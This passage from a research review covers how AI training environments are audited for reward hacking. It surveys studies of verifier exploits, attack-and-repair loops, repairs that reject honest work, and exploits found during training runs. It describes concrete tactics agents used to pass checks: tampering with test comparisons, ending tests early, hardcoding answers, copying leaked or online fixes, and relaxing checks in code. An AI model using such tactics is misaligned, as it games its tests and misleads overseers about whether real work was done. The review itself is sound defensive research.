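The number of tasks counted as exploitable can vary even when the attacks are the same. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), which describes the resulting dataset, lists 331 of 1,860 tasks as exploitable. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports 409 of 1,860, from the same number of successful attacks as the first study. The studies by Zhong and Zeng agree on one collection, SETA, so they differ only on the several overlapping versions of another, Terminal-Bench, where they may have counted duplicate tasks differently.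 Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, one study found 15 per cent exploitable and the other found 53 per cent.

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used a stricter test for exploits. For 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known collection of real bugs, Rajan ran each passing patch (a proposed code change) and the reference fix on the same inputs, and counted the patch as an exploit only if it behaved differently on at least one of them. Eleven tasks, or 22.4 per cent, were exploitable by this standard. But a difference isn't always a mistake, and only four of the 11 tasks had a difference on an input that the bug report described.

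Rajan also compared the text of the passing patches with the reference fix, because an attacker sometimes submits the correct solution. When the attacking model could see none of the reference fix, 28 of its 91 passing patches over three runs matched it, apart from details such as spacing and comments. The model often labelled these patches as the true fix. Counting every pass as an exploit would have reported correct work as cheating.

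The attacker's ability matters at least as much as the oracle. Rajan repeated the audit with a newer model, which exploited 35 of the 49 tasks across three runs, but only 28 or 29 in each run. The older model had therefore missed at least 24 exploitable tasks. Both models had seen the first 30 lines of the reference fix, which an agent in training would not see. Without those lines, the newer model's exploit rate fell from 57.8 to 32 per cent.

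### Attack, repair, attack again

Zhong and colleagues turned their audit into a loop of three language-model agents. The first looks for an exploit, the second changes the verifier to block it, and the third checks that the task can still be solved without an exploit by trying to solve it. Then the first agent attacks the repaired verifier.

Zeng and colleagues extended the loop by moving the verifier into its own sandbox, which receives only the files the agent is supposed to produce. A relatively weak model carried out the attacks and repairs, and stronger models then attacked the result. The table shows how one of them, Claude Opus 5, did on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

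| Rounds of attack and repair | Successful attacks without the verifier's code | Successful attacks with the verifier's code | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| 0 (separate sandbox only) | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| 15 | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

The separate sandbox more than halved the success rate of attackers that couldn't read the verifier's code, before anyone had looked for a particular exploit. Five rounds of repair halved the rate again, but the next ten barely changed it. An attacker that could read the code still succeeded in most attempts, so an auditor who tested only with attackers that couldn't might wrongly conclude that the work was nearly done.

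Repeating the search helps because one repair often leads the attacker to another weakness. In one task, which asked for a correction to an astronomy library, the first repair stopped agents from replacing the tests with their own. Later attacks tampered with the function that compared the answers, invented answers for the known test cases, and ended the tests early. Each prompted another repair. Zeng and colleagues also tried making a single repair to each task after collecting up to 15 successful attacks on it. Attacks without the code then succeeded 24.5 per cent of the time, about twice as often as after repeated repair.

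These experiments also support reading the verifier's code. On one of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, about fast GPU programs, none of 49 attempts without access to that code found a particular way to falsify the speed measurement, while attackers that could read it found the method twice.

Neither study trained a model on the repaired tasks, so the table shows only how well those tasks resisted agents instructed to cheat. An agent in training does not receive that instruction, but it makes far more attempts.

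### Repairs that reject honest work

Audits also need to measure how often honest solutions pass, because a verifier that rejects everything has no exploits. After Zhong and colleagues repaired 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1 to 65.2 per cent. In one task, the model had to debug a statistical program, and the repaired verifier compared part of the program's calculation with a reference. This blocked programs that only appeared to finish the calculation, but it also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different formula.

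In another experiment, with KernelBench, a collection of graphics-processor tasks, the researchers checked each repair only against the reference solution. The final verifier blocked every attack in their test set but also rejected every honest attempt. The repairs had blocked the standard method shown in the task instructions, and nobody noticed because the reference solution didn't use that method. After a language model relaxed two of the defences, 98 per cent of one model's honest attempts passed again and the attacks still failed.

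Zeng and colleagues therefore put every repair through three checks. A reviewer looks for changes to the task's requirements, the verifier runs on saved honest solutions, and an agent solves the task from scratch. Without these checks, the final pass rate for honest attempts was 71.2 per cent instead of 91.2 per cent. Attacks also succeeded less often without them, so a team that measured only attacks would have preferred the worse verifier.

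Running a repair is a more reliable check than asking a language model whether it works. Rajan had models write tests to block known exploits, and 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result rejected the reference fix. In one set of repairs, a model acting as judge rated seven of eight exploitable tasks as now safe, but running the tests confirmed only one.

A game needs the same kind of check, since a rule that stops box surfing may also stop agents from climbing ramps. An auditor could list the things agents must still be able to do and test each one after every repair. Replaying old recordings would work less well, because a small change to the physics can make the recorded actions lead to a different result, even when they involved no exploit.

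### What training still turned up

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes repeated screening before a real training run. A common exploit in its coding tasks was copying an already published fix. Xiaomi removed leftover files and later versions of the code, restricted network access, and had an agent look for remaining shortcuts, guided by examples from earlier training experiments. The agent found many that Xiaomi had neither seen in training nor covered in its clean-up. Xiaomi kept closing these shortcuts and rerunning the agent until the agent could not exploit any of the environments.

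The final training run still produced exploits. The confirmed share of exploits stayed below 2 per cent of attempts throughout, but each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so a single step could include nearly 500 confirmed exploits. The percentage is a poor measure of how many different exploits the screening missed, because those attempts could all use the same shortcut or each use a different one.

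The low figure also reflects how Xiaomi graded attempts during training. A language model compared groups of attempts, and Xiaomi set an attempt's reward to zero when the model confirmed that the attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, so training gave the policy little incentive to repeat the exploit. A patch that fooled the tests in some other way might not have counted as a confirmed exploit. In comparison runs without this grading, policies increasingly hid errors and relaxed checks in the code to pass the tests.

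Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) audited 147 environments before training teams of language-model agents on them, but write in *Avalon-M1* that "the real test came during training". During the run they made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories, which hold the environments' code. They don't report how many problems the earlier audit found.

Many of the fixes were unrelated to exploits. For example, faults ended sessions early in 49 repositories, and 34 repositories had wrongly graded or broken tasks. The next table covers the faults that let agents earn undeserved reward. For each fault, the last column lists a suggested check, inferred from its cause, that would not have needed a trained agent.

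| Fault | Repositories fixed | Possible check before training |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback reveals the answer or the hidden tests | 60 | Search every message the agent can see for the reference answer |
| One constant answer earns much of the score | 16 | Score a program that always gives that answer |
| An existing program does work the agent should do | 15 | List every program the agent's work can call or copy |
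| The solution is still in the files, their history or online | 14 | Search all three for the reference solution |
| The reward favours passive play or needless actions | 11 | Score an agent that does nothing, and one that repeats an action |
| The agent's program stores the expected answers | 2 | Run the program on newly generated cases |

Some of these checks are easy. One task asked agents to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. An interpreter that printed "error" for every input got three-quarters of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. An auditor could have found this with a one-line program, without already knowing about the exploit. Zarov and colleagues now recommend checking that constant, empty and do-nothing policies score about zero.

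Others are much harder. In a task to write a compiler, the designers expected agents to store answers for the public test programs, so they also tested altered versions of those programs, with only the names and spacing changed. One agent built a table of answers that recognised all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247 points, against 289 for the best legitimate compiler. The weakness of the defence became clear only when an agent worked against it.

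When one exploit was blocked, agents sometimes found another. After the team removed later versions of the code from one set of tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the original project or its fix from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. Similarly, after changes to the boundary penalty in the food protection game, the hiders found another way to keep the frozen seekers from the food.

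To catch such changes, the team inspected between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days. Automatic checks looked for impossible results, unusual numbers of crashes, suspicious commands, and large groups of sessions with identical scores. The team also reconstructed the work from the three best sessions in each environment to see what it did. They conclude that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", and that many kinds of fault first appeared in agents' attempts rather than in code review.

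IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a similar routine but gives no rates. The company cleans its environments, blocks forbidden actions while agents work, and reviews the recordings afterwards. It uses the exploits it finds in each training run to improve the blocking rules for the next.

### What share did the audits miss?

An estimate of the missed share needs two counts from the same environments:

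share missed = D / (B + D)

B is the number of exploitable tasks that the audit found, and D is the number discovered only later. Xiaomi reports its later exploits as a share of attempts, which doesn't give D. Zarov and colleagues have no figure for B, and many of their 305 fixes were for ordinary faults.

The two projects overlap in a MiMo coding environment, where Zarov and colleagues found that 519 of 2,698 tasks still contained the finished solution. If Xiaomi's agent screened those same copies, it missed a serious leak in almost a fifth of them. But Xiaomi may have trained on cleaner copies, so this doesn't show that its screening failed.

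Rajan comes closest to supplying both counts, using DeepSWE, a collection of long programming tasks. A language model attacked each of 112 tasks once without seeing the tests and once with them, and exploited nine. Rajan then examined 1,344 passing patches that five leading models had produced for the 103 tasks that remained after fixes and exclusions. Twelve of these patches, spread over eight tasks, were wrong. If the 103 tasks are the original 112 without the nine exploited ones, as the arithmetic suggests, the attack missed

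8 / (9 + 8) = 47 per cent

of the tasks now known to accept wrong work. The real share could be higher, since tasks that neither search caught appear in neither count. It is also only a rough guide to training. The patches came from a public ranking, some may be honest mistakes, and language models made the final judgement on each. An audit with more than two attempts per task would probably have missed fewer.

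Many exploits also remain after careful human repair. Rajan reports that the maintainers of another collection, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 hours of engineers' time repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. A language model given the same two attempts then found exploits in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version.

Models not told to cheat exploit tasks less often than these rates suggest. Rajan checked 873 patches that had passed their tests, all from data already used to train a coding model, and judged 60 (6.9 per cent) to be wrong fixes. The rate was 5.4 per cent in a second training set and 2.3 per cent in a third. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the attack rates because the collections differ, but models probably don't use many of the loopholes that an audit finds. The faulty locking rule in hide-and-seek also seems to have gone unused.

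### From software tasks to simulated physics

Most of the faults these audits found are design gaps, so the evidence is most relevant to exploits such as running off behind a box. It provides little information about engine errors, because none of the audits tested a physics engine.

The closest work to physics is Rajan's study of scientific tasks, where a grader checks results such as fitted measurements or reconstructed maps. An agent given an hour per task to exploit the graders failed on all 61 tasks it finished. Rajan also corrupted correct results from 40 tasks in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and gave them to the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results, including a map whose values were all 34 per cent too high, although the agent had exploited none of these five tasks. An auditor could test a simulator's oracles in the same way, by adding a little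 energy to a recording of correct motion and seeing whether the energy check rejects it.

Language models also make unusually good attackers because they already know many common shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues argue that an attacker from the same generation as the model in training is unlikely to miss exploits that model would find. The hide-and-seek agents learned from scratch, so an auditor in 2019 had no comparable attacker.

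Agents' prior knowledge can also cause problems that inspecting the environment's code would not reveal. In a cricket-betting environment, Zarov and colleagues found that agents won 61.8 per cent of their bets, compared with the 57.5 per cent implied by the market odds. The agents may have remembered the results of old matches.

All KernelBench tasks share one verifier, and all the hide-and-seek arenas share one engine and one set of rules, so a repair made for one task or arena protects the rest. After Zeng and colleagues made their repairs, Claude Opus 5, attacking without the verifier's code, never succeeded on KernelBench but succeeded 35.1 per cent of the time on SETA's more varied tasks. This is encouraging for anyone auditing a single simulator, although a missed exploit would also do more damage there. One bad task among thousands affects a small part of the training, whereas every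 hide-and-seek episode with a ramp and a loose box gave the seekers a chance to surf.

Regular inspection during training should also work for physics exploits with few changes. Box surfing hardly showed in the statistics that Baker and colleagues tracked, but someone watching the seekers' best episodes every few days would probably have noticed it soon after it emerged, without having to guess what to look for.
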